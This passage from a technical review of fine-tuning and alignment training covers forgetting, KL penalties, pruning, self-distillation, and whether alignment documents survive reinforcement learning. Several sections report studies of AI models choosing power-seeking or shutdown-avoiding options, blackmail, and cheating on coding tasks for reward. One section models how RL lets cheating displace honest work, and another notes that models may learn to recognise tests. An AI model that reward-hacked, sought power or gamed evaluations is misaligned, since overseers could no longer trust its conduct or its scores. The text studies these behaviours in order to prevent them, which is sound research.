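*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* compares models with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned to the same loss at different learning rates. The models trained at higher rates lost more of their general ability. Within a single update, the drift in the model's internal representations grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while each further increase in step size reduced the loss by less. Many small steps can therefore reach a given loss with less drift than a few large ones. The main text does not specify whether fine-tuning updated every weight.

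Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* how much the learning rate and batch size can affect what a model retains. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools, evidently with all the weights, since they leave low-rank training to future work. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the best run, but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. They also trained the model on chemistry questions and then on tool use. At one setting, the second stage erased much of the model's chemistry ability, but at a lower learning rate and batch size, the model learned to use tools and kept that ability.

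A developer who looks only at performance on the new task will tend to choose the destructive setting. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training loss and in how far the weights had moved, but neither identified the runs with severe forgetting. The developer therefore has to test earlier abilities directly, though a few kinds of test may be enough. On all three of their new tasks, testing only knowledge, maths and refusal led to the same choice of settings as using all nine kinds of test.

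Training takes longer at a lower learning rate. In Marek and colleagues' small models, once the learning rate was low, halving it doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. With replay, they could keep a high learning rate with little forgetting.

De Guzman's training stages on GPT-2 XL were so short that lowering the learning rate alone might have left the model almost unchanged. Smaller batches would have given him more updates from the same samples. Joshi and colleagues found that, below the learning rate at which severe forgetting began, models trained with smaller batches generally learned as much or more without extra forgetting.

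### Penalising distance from the previous checkpoint

A developer can also add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the previous checkpoint. The penalty can apply to the weights, for example as λΣᵢ|θᵢ − θᵢ,old|, or to the output probabilities, as β times the KL divergence from the old model. Both penalties require storing a second copy of the model, and the KL penalty also requires running that copy on the training texts.

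In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty while training all the weights of two 3-billion-parameter chat models on maths or programming. They made 112 comparisons with the original models on behaviours such as refusal, truthfulness, bias and willingness to accept correction. They counted a behaviour as equivalent only if the data ruled out a change of more than five points in either direction.

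| β | Average change | Shifted | Equivalent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change. It also undid some improvements, because it pulls the model back towards its old behaviour, whether good or bad. This is a drawback in a staged pipeline, where most stages are meant to change the model's behaviour. For example, if a document stage left the model willing to help with break-ins, a strong penalty in the refusal stage would help preserve that willingness.

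A narrower penalty might avoid some of this conflict. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the KL term only to tokens related to safety and leaves the rest of the response free to change. Its experiments train rank-8 adapters, so they don't show how the method works with full-weight training.

### Pruning the update

After a stage has finished, a developer can still reverse part of it. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, reset many of the changed weights to their old values. For an old weight W and its change ΔW, they calculate

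S = |ΔW| − m|ΔW|/|W| = |ΔW|(1 − m/|W|)

where m is the average size of the old weights in that matrix. They keep the changes with the highest scores. Suppose m is 0.02 and two weights have each changed by 0.001. If the first was originally 0.04, its change scores 0.0005. If the second was 0.01, its change scores −0.001 and is among the first to go. The rule assumes that a change does more damage when it is large compared with the weight it alters.

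They tested it on Llama3-8B after training on RTE, the sentence-inference task that Pandey also used. They measured general ability as an average over knowledge, Chinese, maths and code.

| Method | RTE | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.9% | 62.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.0% | 14.0% |
| Full fine-tuning with a weight penalty | 84.3% | 56.2% |
| Averaging the old and new weights | 88.9% | 43.3% |
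| LoRA | 86.6% | 62.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, then pruning | 89.7% | 62.4% |

Pruning restored general ability and kept the new skill without further training or old data. Before pruning, the fully fine-tuned model could no longer solve any programming problems, which is unusually severe damage for such a small task. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that gentler training might have avoided much of it. The table therefore shows that pruning can repair a badly damaged model, but it is weak evidence that pruning works better than careful training. Huang and colleagues report that pruning also helps when a model learns tasks in sequence. They did not test refusals or other traits. Pruning discards most of a stage's changes, so it could also discard traits learned in that stage.

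### Training on the model's own answers

Fine-tuning on correct examples can still cause forgetting if their style differs from the model's own. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple linear classifier with several outputs that mean the same thing. Training it to favour one wording can shift the boundary between different meanings, so that it misclassifies earlier examples it used to get right. This is a reason to have the model rephrase the target answers in its own words, though language models are far more complicated than the classifier in the proof.

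Self-distillation fine-tuning takes the idea further. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student sees only the prompt x and writes a response y. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the same model that also sees an expert's demonstration d. At each token, training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

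L(θ) = Σₜ KL(p(· | x, d, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ̄) ‖ p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ))

where θ̄ is a running average of the student's weights. Kutasov and colleagues' method of deleting an instruction before training is similar, but there the instructed model writes the responses in advance. Here the student writes them during training, so the data keeps up with the model.

On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when shown a demonstration. The model shown the demonstration served as the teacher, and its answers were closer to the base model's than those of a model trained by SFT (a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26). In a second experiment, one model learned chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn. With self-distillation it kept each skill as it learned the next, while with SFT each skill declined as soon as the next stage began. Training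 on a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than full self-distillation. The main text does not specify whether training changed all the weights.

The method uses about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak to learn much from a demonstration in its prompt, so the method would be a poor choice for GPT-2 XL. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. The method did not work well for large changes in how a model writes, such as getting it to reason step by step, so it may be less suited to a stage that introduces a new persona.

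Shenfeld and colleagues had picked the settings for each method by its score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues chose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities, and much of the difference disappeared:

| New task | Gain, SFT | Gain, self-distillation | Earlier abilities lost, SFT | Earlier abilities lost, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 37.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
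| Tool use | 28.5 | 28.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 26.7 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

Self-distillation clearly outperformed SFT only on the bar exam questions. It also caused less forgetting when the learning rate was badly chosen, so it may suit a developer who can't do many trial runs, although each run takes more compute. For other developers, SFT at a carefully chosen learning rate is the sensible first thing to try.

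### Mixing and starting points for Gemini

In its work on Gemini 3 Flash, Google DeepMind used synthetic chats that each gave the model an occasion to show a desired trait, so the chats left out many ordinary kinds of request. The team found that training on these chats alone, after the usual chat training, was much more likely to cause strange collapses in behaviour, besides the damage to tool use described earlier. Mixing them with the ordinary chats in a single stage, starting from an earlier checkpoint, helped a lot.

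This remedy makes the pipeline less sequential. It mixes ordinary chats with the synthetic ones and also starts training from a different checkpoint. The team does not separate the effects of these two changes or give figures for the improvement.

The evidence that document training works better from a pretrained checkpoint than from a chat-trained one is just as informal. The team calls the claim speculation, and it generally did not run comprehensive ablations of its changes to document training.

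Other work suggests that an even earlier checkpoint might be better. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* reports that, in SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly for checkpoints taken after this decline began. Kotha and Liang also recommend starting before the decline, because their small models learned much more from new data introduced within the original learning-rate schedule. But few companies publish such checkpoints, so this option is mostly open to developers who do their own pretraining.

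### A test protocol for a staged pipeline

None of these remedies is reliable enough to use without checking. A developer could test a staged pipeline as follows:

1. **Write the tests first.** Each stage needs a test of what it should teach and a test of its likely side effects, such as needless refusals. Some tests should cover abilities that play no part in replay. They should require written answers as well as multiple choice, because Joshi and colleagues found most of the forgetting in written answers.
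2. **Rerun every earlier test after every stage.** The drop since the end of a test's own stage shows how much the model has forgotten. With one test per stage, a ten-stage pipeline needs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 test runs.
3. **Track individual answers.** In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy rose by 0.05 points, but the model had lost 3.56% of the answers and gained a different 3.61%. For a safety test, the developer should look at which refusals disappeared.
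4. **Repeat the whole pipeline with several seeds.** If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two pipelines with m runs each has a standard error of s√(2/m). With s at 5 points and five runs each, that is about 3.2 points, so a difference of 3 points would mean little.
5. **Set a margin for "preserved" in advance.** Failing to detect a change doesn't show that a behaviour survived. Elcock and colleagues' five-point margin makes this explicit, and even with their strongest penalty, 53 of the 112 comparisons were unclear.
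6. **Train one mixed stage for comparison.** It should use the same base model, the same examples and the same amount of computation, including any spent on replay. The developer should choose the learning rate for both versions by the same rule, counting old abilities as well as new ones.

The last comparison is most often missing from work on staged training, and staging may well do worse in it. When Kotha and Liang held total computation fixed, saving all the new data for a final stage without replay gave the worst result of any schedule they tried, for both maths and instructions. Moving some of the new data into the first stage improved both. However, they measured only loss on the new material, so a pipeline meant to teach principles before refusals would need its own test.

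## Whether the trained behaviour survives reinforcement learning

Leading models go through large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) after their supervised stages. Much of it is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program sets the reward by checking the model's answers to maths, coding or similar problems. If RL undid the effect of training on documents and demonstrations, that training would be of little use for a leading model. RL tends to cause less forgetting than SFT, but it reinforces any trick that gets past the checker. Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, UK, thinks that long RL runs may be the most critical source of misalignment, because they can reward flattery, apparent success and unauthorised shortcuts.

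### Good and bad AI in the pretraining data

Much of the recent work builds on *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, January 2026), which trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, so every weight could change. The researchers suspected that a model learns from articles and stories how people expect an AI to behave, and then behaves that way. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model received only ordinary data, and another received data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents about an AI facing a high-stakes choice, which made up about 1% of the data in both stages. The AI acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

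They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one that would help the AI gain power, avoid shutdown or the like. For 2,671 of these they had generated matching documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option:

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
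|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents worked just as well on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers. However, both sets of questions gave a short scenario with two options, and choosing between two options is much easier than acting well in a long task.

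All four models then went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs, so the pipeline did use preference labels. Afterwards, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues did not test RL, and they ran each condition only once because a single run took about 20,000 hours of GPU time.

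The documents also worked when they were added late in training. In one variant, Tice and colleagues added them only in a short extra stage at the end, with 500 million tokens of documents and an equal amount of replay. After SFT and DPO, this model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had read documents throughout and had seen about eleven times as many. This result supports a guess by a reader of the LessWrong post on *Alignment Pretraining* that the effect lasts because of what the documents contain, regardless of when they appear in training. It also helps developers who can't afford to repeat pretraining.

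### Anthropic's four checkpoints

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues tested whether such gains last through RL. They prepared four checkpoints of a Haiku-class model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones:

1. ordinary chat and agent data only
2. documents about Claude's constitution, then the same ordinary data
3. constitution documents, then high-quality demonstrations of harmless behaviour
4. constitution documents, then conversations in which the model explains its values in line with the constitution

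They then ran RL on tasks that target harmlessness. The checkpoints that were more aligned at the start stayed more aligned throughout the run on the agentic misalignment evaluation, the constitution tests and a broader automated assessment. They showed more admirable behaviour as well as less misconduct. The researchers present these results in graphs without exact figures, and they do not say whether they trained all the weights.

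The first two checkpoints differ only in the documents, so comparing them isolates the documents' effect. But no checkpoint had the good demonstrations without the documents, so the experiment can't show whether the demonstrations' effect would have lasted on its own. Kutasov and colleagues write that the documents interact positively with RL, but that would require the lead to grow during RL, and a steady lead shows only that the two effects are additive.

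Harmlessness training is also an easy test, because it rewards much the same conduct the documents describe. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating. Geodesic Research makes the same point and adds that Anthropic published too little detail for anyone to replicate the work.

Anthropic's released models provide some evidence from complete training pipelines. Anthropic reports in its shorter account that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation. But Anthropic also improved its RL tasks and rewards over the same period, and Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test. The scores show that a model can go through large-scale RL and still behave well on this test, but not that the documents preserved the behaviour.

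### OpenAI's reasoning model

OpenAI had published a less encouraging result in March 2026. Its researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents, about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of bad-AI documents, and the third on neither. They then trained all three with SFT and RL on maths, coding and reasoning questions, leaving out safety training because it might have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect. The researchers do not say whether training on the documents changed all the weights.

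On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good documents best and the one trained on bad documents worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models scored much higher than those in the original study, which left less room for a difference.

Seven chat tests covered deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic, removal of safety checks, blackmail and other misconduct. The model trained on good documents and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same on five tests. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained without documents on all seven. The agentic tests included secret rule-breaking and coding problems that a model could pass only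 by cheating. The three models' average scores on the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

OpenAI's researchers conclude that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, but RL may not have been what removed them. On the nearby questions, the scores of the model trained on good documents and the model given none stayed level or fell slightly during RL, so the gap between them must have been fairly small when RL began. On every chat test except blackmail, alignment improved during RL. Either the other models caught up with the one trained on good documents, or they had never been far behind. The experiment is at least as much evidence that the documents failed to generalise as that RL erased what they taught.

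### Which differences could explain the disagreement

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Haiku-class | o4-mini-sized |
| Documents | Claude's constitution, with stories in the full corpus of over 300 million tokens | 340 million tokens about various AIs making a good or bad choice |
| Demonstrations | Ordinary data, or good conduct in two checkpoints | Reasoning, with no safety examples |
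| RL | Harmlessness tasks | Maths, coding and reasoning |
| Tests | Agentic misalignment, constitution questions, automated assessment | Tice and colleagues' questions, seven chat tests, agentic tests |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both companies tested for blackmail, and on that test OpenAI's model trained on good documents also did better. Most of OpenAI's null results come from tests that Anthropic did not run.

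The main reason for the difference might be the content of the documents. It is unlikely to be the amount of text, which was similar. Anthropic's documents describe Claude and the principles behind its conduct, and the later chat data trains the model to be Claude. OpenAI's documents describe many fictional systems, such as a data-centre monitor named Astra, and a model could learn how these systems behave without treating the descriptions as being about itself. But Anthropic also reduced misalignment, before any RL, with only 14 million tokens of stories about a well-behaved AI, so documents don't have to describe the model itself to have some effect.

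Demonstrations probably explain less, because Anthropic's second checkpoint had no special demonstrations of good conduct and still kept its advantage over the first. Its ordinary data did include a small amount of safety material, which might have helped the model connect the documents to its own behaviour, whereas OpenAI's models had no similar material.

The kind of RL is the most important difference. Suppose a model can approach a task honestly (A), cheat (B) or make a hopeless attempt that earns nothing. Let p be the probability of each approach, r its average reward and r̄ the average over all attempts. For a simple softmax model, RL changes the log odds of A over B at a rate proportional to

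p_A(r_A − r̄) − p_B(r_B − r̄)

If honesty and cheating both always earn 1, this becomes (1 − r̄)(p_A − p_B), so whichever approach was more common at the start increases its lead. Geodesic Research's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates this "rich-get-richer" effect. The effect is a reason to expect a good starting checkpoint to matter a great deal when both approaches earn the same reward.

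A good start is less secure when cheating pays better. Say that honest attempts succeed half the time and cheating always works, and that the model begins with 65% honest attempts, 5% cheating and 30% hopeless ones. The average reward is 0.375, and the formula gives

0.65 × (0.5 − 0.375) − 0.05 × (1 − 0.375) ≈ 0.05

Honest attempts become more common at first. But once the hopeless attempts are gone, the average reward is above 0.5, so honest attempts earn less than average and cheating replaces them. The good start only delays this, unless the run ends early or the model cheats so rarely that training never samples a cheating attempt. Harmlessness RL avoids the problem because it rewards the good behaviour more than the bad.

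In another OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an ordinary RL mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. With the same amount of computation, this model beat the ordinary one on 44 of 53 alignment tests and scored 9.1 points higher on average across all 53. When the 5% came only from health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. The main account does not specify whether all the weights changed.

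Anthropic's harmlessness tasks may well have had a similarly broad effect, and OpenAI left this influence out of its document experiment on purpose. Jagadeesh and colleagues showed that RL can teach good behaviour directly, but they did not compare models with and without alignment documents, so their result does not show whether RL preserves what an earlier stage taught.

Reasoning RL does not seem to do much damage by itself. Elcock and colleagues found that RLVR shifted their measures of alignment by 1.53 points on average, less than SFT did. They probably trained all the weights, as they did in their tests of the KL penalty. But their models had already been through chat training, and a trait learned only from documents may be more fragile.

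Results can also depend on when researchers measure. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracked answers that resemble power-seeking across released checkpoints of OLMo 3. These answers became more common during DPO and early RL, peaked near step 200, then fell below their post-SFT level. A researcher who stopped at step 200 would have concluded that RL makes such answers more common in this model. It is unclear from the study's summary whether RL trained every weight.

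### Replacing demonstrations with rewards

The closest thing to a replication came in September 2026, when Baines and colleagues added RL to their experiments with an invented trading world. As before, the documents described a clerk who follows a charter, and in the training tasks the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. One version of the last stage rewarded the model for correct assignments instead of showing it examples of them. The researchers trained all the weights of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma base model on the documents, then added the resulting weight change to the public chat version. They used an adapter for both SFT and RL.

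After SFT, the charter documents still had a clear effect. The paper's text reports a 34% increase in charter choices, although its full results list 40% with the documents and 20% without. After RL in which the models answered without reasoning first, those trained with and without the documents differed by only 8%, and both mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the models could reason before answering, the documents gave a moderate advantage before RL, and this advantage shrank slightly over 256 steps of training.

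In its reasoning, the model trained on the charter sometimes quoted it word for word to narrow down the options, then picked the cheapest crew anyway. One possible reason is that finding the lowest price is simple, while the charter requires several comparisons in the right order. A model that tries to follow the charter would then make more mistakes and earn less reward, even though both rules lead to the same correct answer. In the formula above, this would make r_A smaller than r_B. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

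This result supports OpenAI's more pessimistic view, but it comes from a single setting with one run per condition, and the comparison model had read fewer documents (50 million tokens against 190 million). A second experiment is evidence against that view. The researchers trained a 31-billion-parameter Gemma on documents about the fictional Python 4 and on 512 SFT examples, then with RL using a tool that ran its code. Use of the language features missing from the SFT examples rose during RL, whereas in the earlier runs it had fallen during SFT. But it levelled off at about 20%, while use of the demonstrated features passed 70%.

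### The effects of stories about bad AI

Training on documents about bad AI made Tice and colleagues' base model behave slightly worse, but after SFT and DPO it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary data. OpenAI's researchers saw a similar result in their chat tests.

They have no firm explanation. One possibility is that any text about AI misconduct makes the subject more salient, so the model later learns good behaviour from fewer examples. The documents may also make a model better at recognising when it is being tested, in which case it would score well without being any safer.

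De Guzman put an evil AI at the start of his GPT-2 XL pipeline because he thought a model should be familiar with harm. These results make that idea more plausible, but they don't show that bad examples are the best way to make a model familiar with harm. Tice and colleagues got much better results with good documents, many of which convey what misconduct looks like by describing an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. Timing also matters. When the researchers added the bad documents only late in training, some models remained worse than the baseline even after SFT and DPO.

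Labelling bad behaviour in training data may make it safer to include. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained all the weights of a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents in which AIs misbehave only when a special token is present. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. When tested without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but not the documents. On broader tests, misalignment was 17% instead of 41%. They do not specify in their main account whether the later stages changed all the weights.

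The documents also reduced the misalignment that the model learned through RL, while the model kept the instruction-following skill it learned from the same training. This is direct evidence that an earlier document stage can influence what a model learns through RL. The method is not yet dependable, because prompts similar to those used in training brought back some of the bad behaviour without the token, and the results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Simply telling the model during fine-tuning that it gives harmful advice worked at least as well.

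### An experiment that would decide

The most informative next step would be to swap the RL stages. Researchers could take three copies of one base model, train one on constitution documents and another on Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents, and give the third no document training. All three would then be trained on the same ordinary chat data. Researchers would put each copy through harmlessness RL and, separately, reasoning RL, for a total of six runs, or eighteen with three seeds each.

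If the constitution documents kept their advantage under both kinds of RL and the other documents did not, their content would explain the disagreement. If both sets kept it only under harmlessness RL, the reward would be the likelier cause. Repeating the runs with and without good demonstrations would show whether the demonstrations also matter. Researchers should run both companies' tests on all the models before, during and after RL, because an effect that faded and one that never existed could produce the same final score.

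The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as survival. Suppose RL cuts misconduct from 60% to 30% in a model without the documents and from 25% to 10% in a model with them. The gap between the models shrinks from 35 percentage points to 20, which suggests that the effect has faded. But the ratio of their odds of misconduct falls only from 4.5 to 3.9, so most of the relative advantage remains.

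A harder version would add a third kind of RL, with coding tasks in which cheating earns more reward than honest work. Geodesic Research has begun a similar project. It plans to rebuild the document and SFT stages on large open models, mostly the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, and then train the models with the kind of agentic RL that companies use for their products.

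## Comparison with preference-based alignment

A program can check a maths answer but not whether advice is considerate or a refusal is polite. For qualities like these, RLHF and DPO learn from comparisons between responses. Training without these comparisons saves some work but loses some information, and several recent studies help to show how much that loss matters.

### The RLHF objective and the DPO loss

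In RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model r on people's comparisons. If a person preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, training raises the probability

P(y⁺ preferred) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A lead of two points, for example, means that the reward model expects people to prefer y⁺ 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise

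J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p_θ(· | x) ‖ p_ref(· | x))

The first term is the average score of the model's responses. In the second term, p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually an SFT checkpoint, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. A reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on, so without the penalty the language model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

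The best possible solution to this problem is

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(p*/p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt compete, so DPO can put the language model's own probabilities in place of the reward model. Its loss for one pair is

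L(θ) = −log σ(βm)

m = log(p_θ(y⁺ | x)/p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻ | x)/p_ref(y⁻ | x))

The margin m measures how much more the good response has gained than the bad one since training began. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write its gradient as

∇L = −βσ(−βm)(∇log p_θ(y⁺ | x) − ∇log p_θ(y⁻ | x))

The factor σ(−βm) starts at one half and shrinks as the margin m grows, so pairs that the model has already learned contribute less to the gradient. SFT on the good response uses only the y⁺ term.

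### One prompt, two answers

Suppose someone asks the invented assistant for a way into a neighbour's email account. The good answer declines and gives a reason, and the bad answer explains how to guess the password. For simplicity, treat each as a single option, with everything else the model might write as another. The table gives the losses for five sets of probabilities, with β = 0.1 for DPO:

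| Model | Good | Bad | Anything else | SFT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 1.61 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.885 | 2.30 | 0.58 |

Model A has the lowest SFT loss, although it helps with the break-in as often as the starting model did. The SFT loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely, regardless of which other answers become less likely. The DPO loss also reflects that model A's bad answer is as likely as before, but models B, C and D all have the same DPO loss. Model D gives the good answer half as often as the starting model did, yet its DPO loss still fell because the probability of the bad answer dropped by a larger factor.

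In a language model, the preferred and rejected answers share weights and often many words, so a DPO step that makes the rejected answer less likely can make the preferred one less likely too. If each answer had a score of its own, the step would raise the preferred answer's score by as much as it lowered the rejected one's, and the preferred answer would always become more likely.

A common remedy is to add SFT back into the loss. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a model for legal, tax and news work at Thomson Reuters, built by training all the weights of the open model Qwen3.5-397B. They add the SFT loss on the preferred response, multiplied by α, to the DPO loss. They set α high for data with strict facts or formats, and low or at zero for style or refusal, where many answers are acceptable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses a similar term to train rank-8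 adapters.

Chen and colleagues also average the margin over tokens, because the length of a response can distort plain DPO. If the good answer has 300 tokens and the bad one 100, raising the log probability of every token in both by 0.01 raises the margin by 3 − 1 = 2. This lowers the loss even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

### What preference data adds

Google DeepMind ran into the problem of falling probabilities when it used DPO to teach traits to Gemini 3 Flash. The team had been teaching traits through SFT on answers written under an instruction to show the trait. For DPO, it paired each of these answers with a rejected one written without the instruction, and used a critique step to make sure the rejected answer did not closely match the trait. Training mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely and did little to make the preferred ones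 more likely.

The team then tried bounded DPO, a variant that limits how much training can reduce the loss by making rejected answers less likely. The results were sometimes slightly better than with SFT, but not consistently, and it was harder to find settings that kept training stable. The team concluded that bounded DPO was not worth using over SFT, but gives no figures and does not say whether it trained all the weights. The rejected answers may also have been fairly good, since a capable model wrote them under ordinary conditions. If so, the pairs would contain little information about serious misconduct.

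A comparison with human judges supports the same conclusion. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) aimed to make a model answer contested questions in line with a framework of Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven experts looked for prompts that existing models handled badly and produced about 2,800 good answers. They also built 5,386 preference pairs, mostly by matching an expert's answer with a model's answer that an expert had rejected.

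The researchers trained three versions of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model through a full pipeline of SFT and DPO. One used only general data, another added the experts' answers to the SFT stage, and the last also added the experts' pairs to the DPO stage. They do not specify whether all the weights changed. Three senior experts compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written them:

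| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data vs added answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Added answers vs added answers and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

SFT on the experts' good answers made a large difference, while DPO on the preference pairs made a small one that could be due to chance (p = 0.166). Most pairs had an expert's answer on the preferred side, so they mainly added information about bad answers. The pairs made up almost 3% of the DPO data, while the experts' answers were only about 0.1% of the SFT data, so dilution doesn't explain the pairs' weak effect. However, the learning rate was fifteen times lower for DPO than for SFT.

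The large gain may partly reflect length. Models trained on the experts' answers wrote about 340 words on average, against 152 for the general model, and longer answers won more often. Following the framework means adding context and careful distinctions, which makes answers longer, so Sencar and colleagues can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. Length can't explain the small difference between the two expert-trained models, since their answers were about equally long. All three models also had general preference training, so the study shows that extra preference pairs added little, but it doesn't show that SFT alone would have been enough.

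Preference data can fail when it covers the wrong situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF was worse than the instructed judge at filtering their honeypot transcripts, though they give no figure. They think this preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in such scenarios.

That result counts against this particular preference model more than against learning from preferences. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to Anthropic's chat-based reinforcement learning tasks for harmlessness, agentic misalignment fell substantially, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools did not help answer them. They used SFT for most of their experiments because it was faster to repeat, but they report similar effects from using their prompt datasets in reinforcement learning with suitable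 rewards. This suggests that the choice of situations mattered more than the training method.

The case for relying on a few good examples goes back to *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without preference data. The paper describes ordinary supervised training and does not mention an adapter. People judged the model's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, which is impressive for 1,000 examples, but they preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57%.

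Two years later, Chu, Zhai and colleagues argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that models trained with SFT tend to memorise their examples, while those trained with reinforcement learning generalise to changed rules and images. Their rewards came from checking outcomes, so the study offers little evidence about training on human preferences. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) counters that ordinary SFT generalises well, even to harder tasks, if the prompts are varied and the answers include step-by-step reasoning. Neither abstract specifies whether training updated all the weights. The dispute concerns reasoning tasks, but Anthropic's difficult-advice data also had varied prompts and explained reasons, and training on it generalised to situations very unlike the examples.

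Examples of bad answers may not fix every weakness of SFT. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that both SFT and DPO concentrate their learning on the first few tokens of a refusal, because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun. If this is right, forcing a response to start with "Sure" could derail a DPO-trained model as easily as an SFT-trained one. The proof assumes that the base model has this tendency, and it simplifies the training process.

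### Forgetting under SFT and DPO

The strongest recent case against a separate SFT stage comes from Chen and colleagues at Thomson Reuters. They report that naive SFT "can rapidly degrade generic capability", even with a broad mixture that includes replay, while DPO tends to be much more robust. They therefore dropped the separate SFT stage but still used its data, including instruction-format examples in the preceding document stage and an SFT term in the DPO loss.

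The paper gives no figures for this comparison. It cites *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same company and shares several researchers, so the two are not independent evidence. Thede and colleagues trained seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data. They apparently changed all the weights, since they tested LoRA separately as a remedy. They then compared each trained model with its original on knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour and instruction-following.

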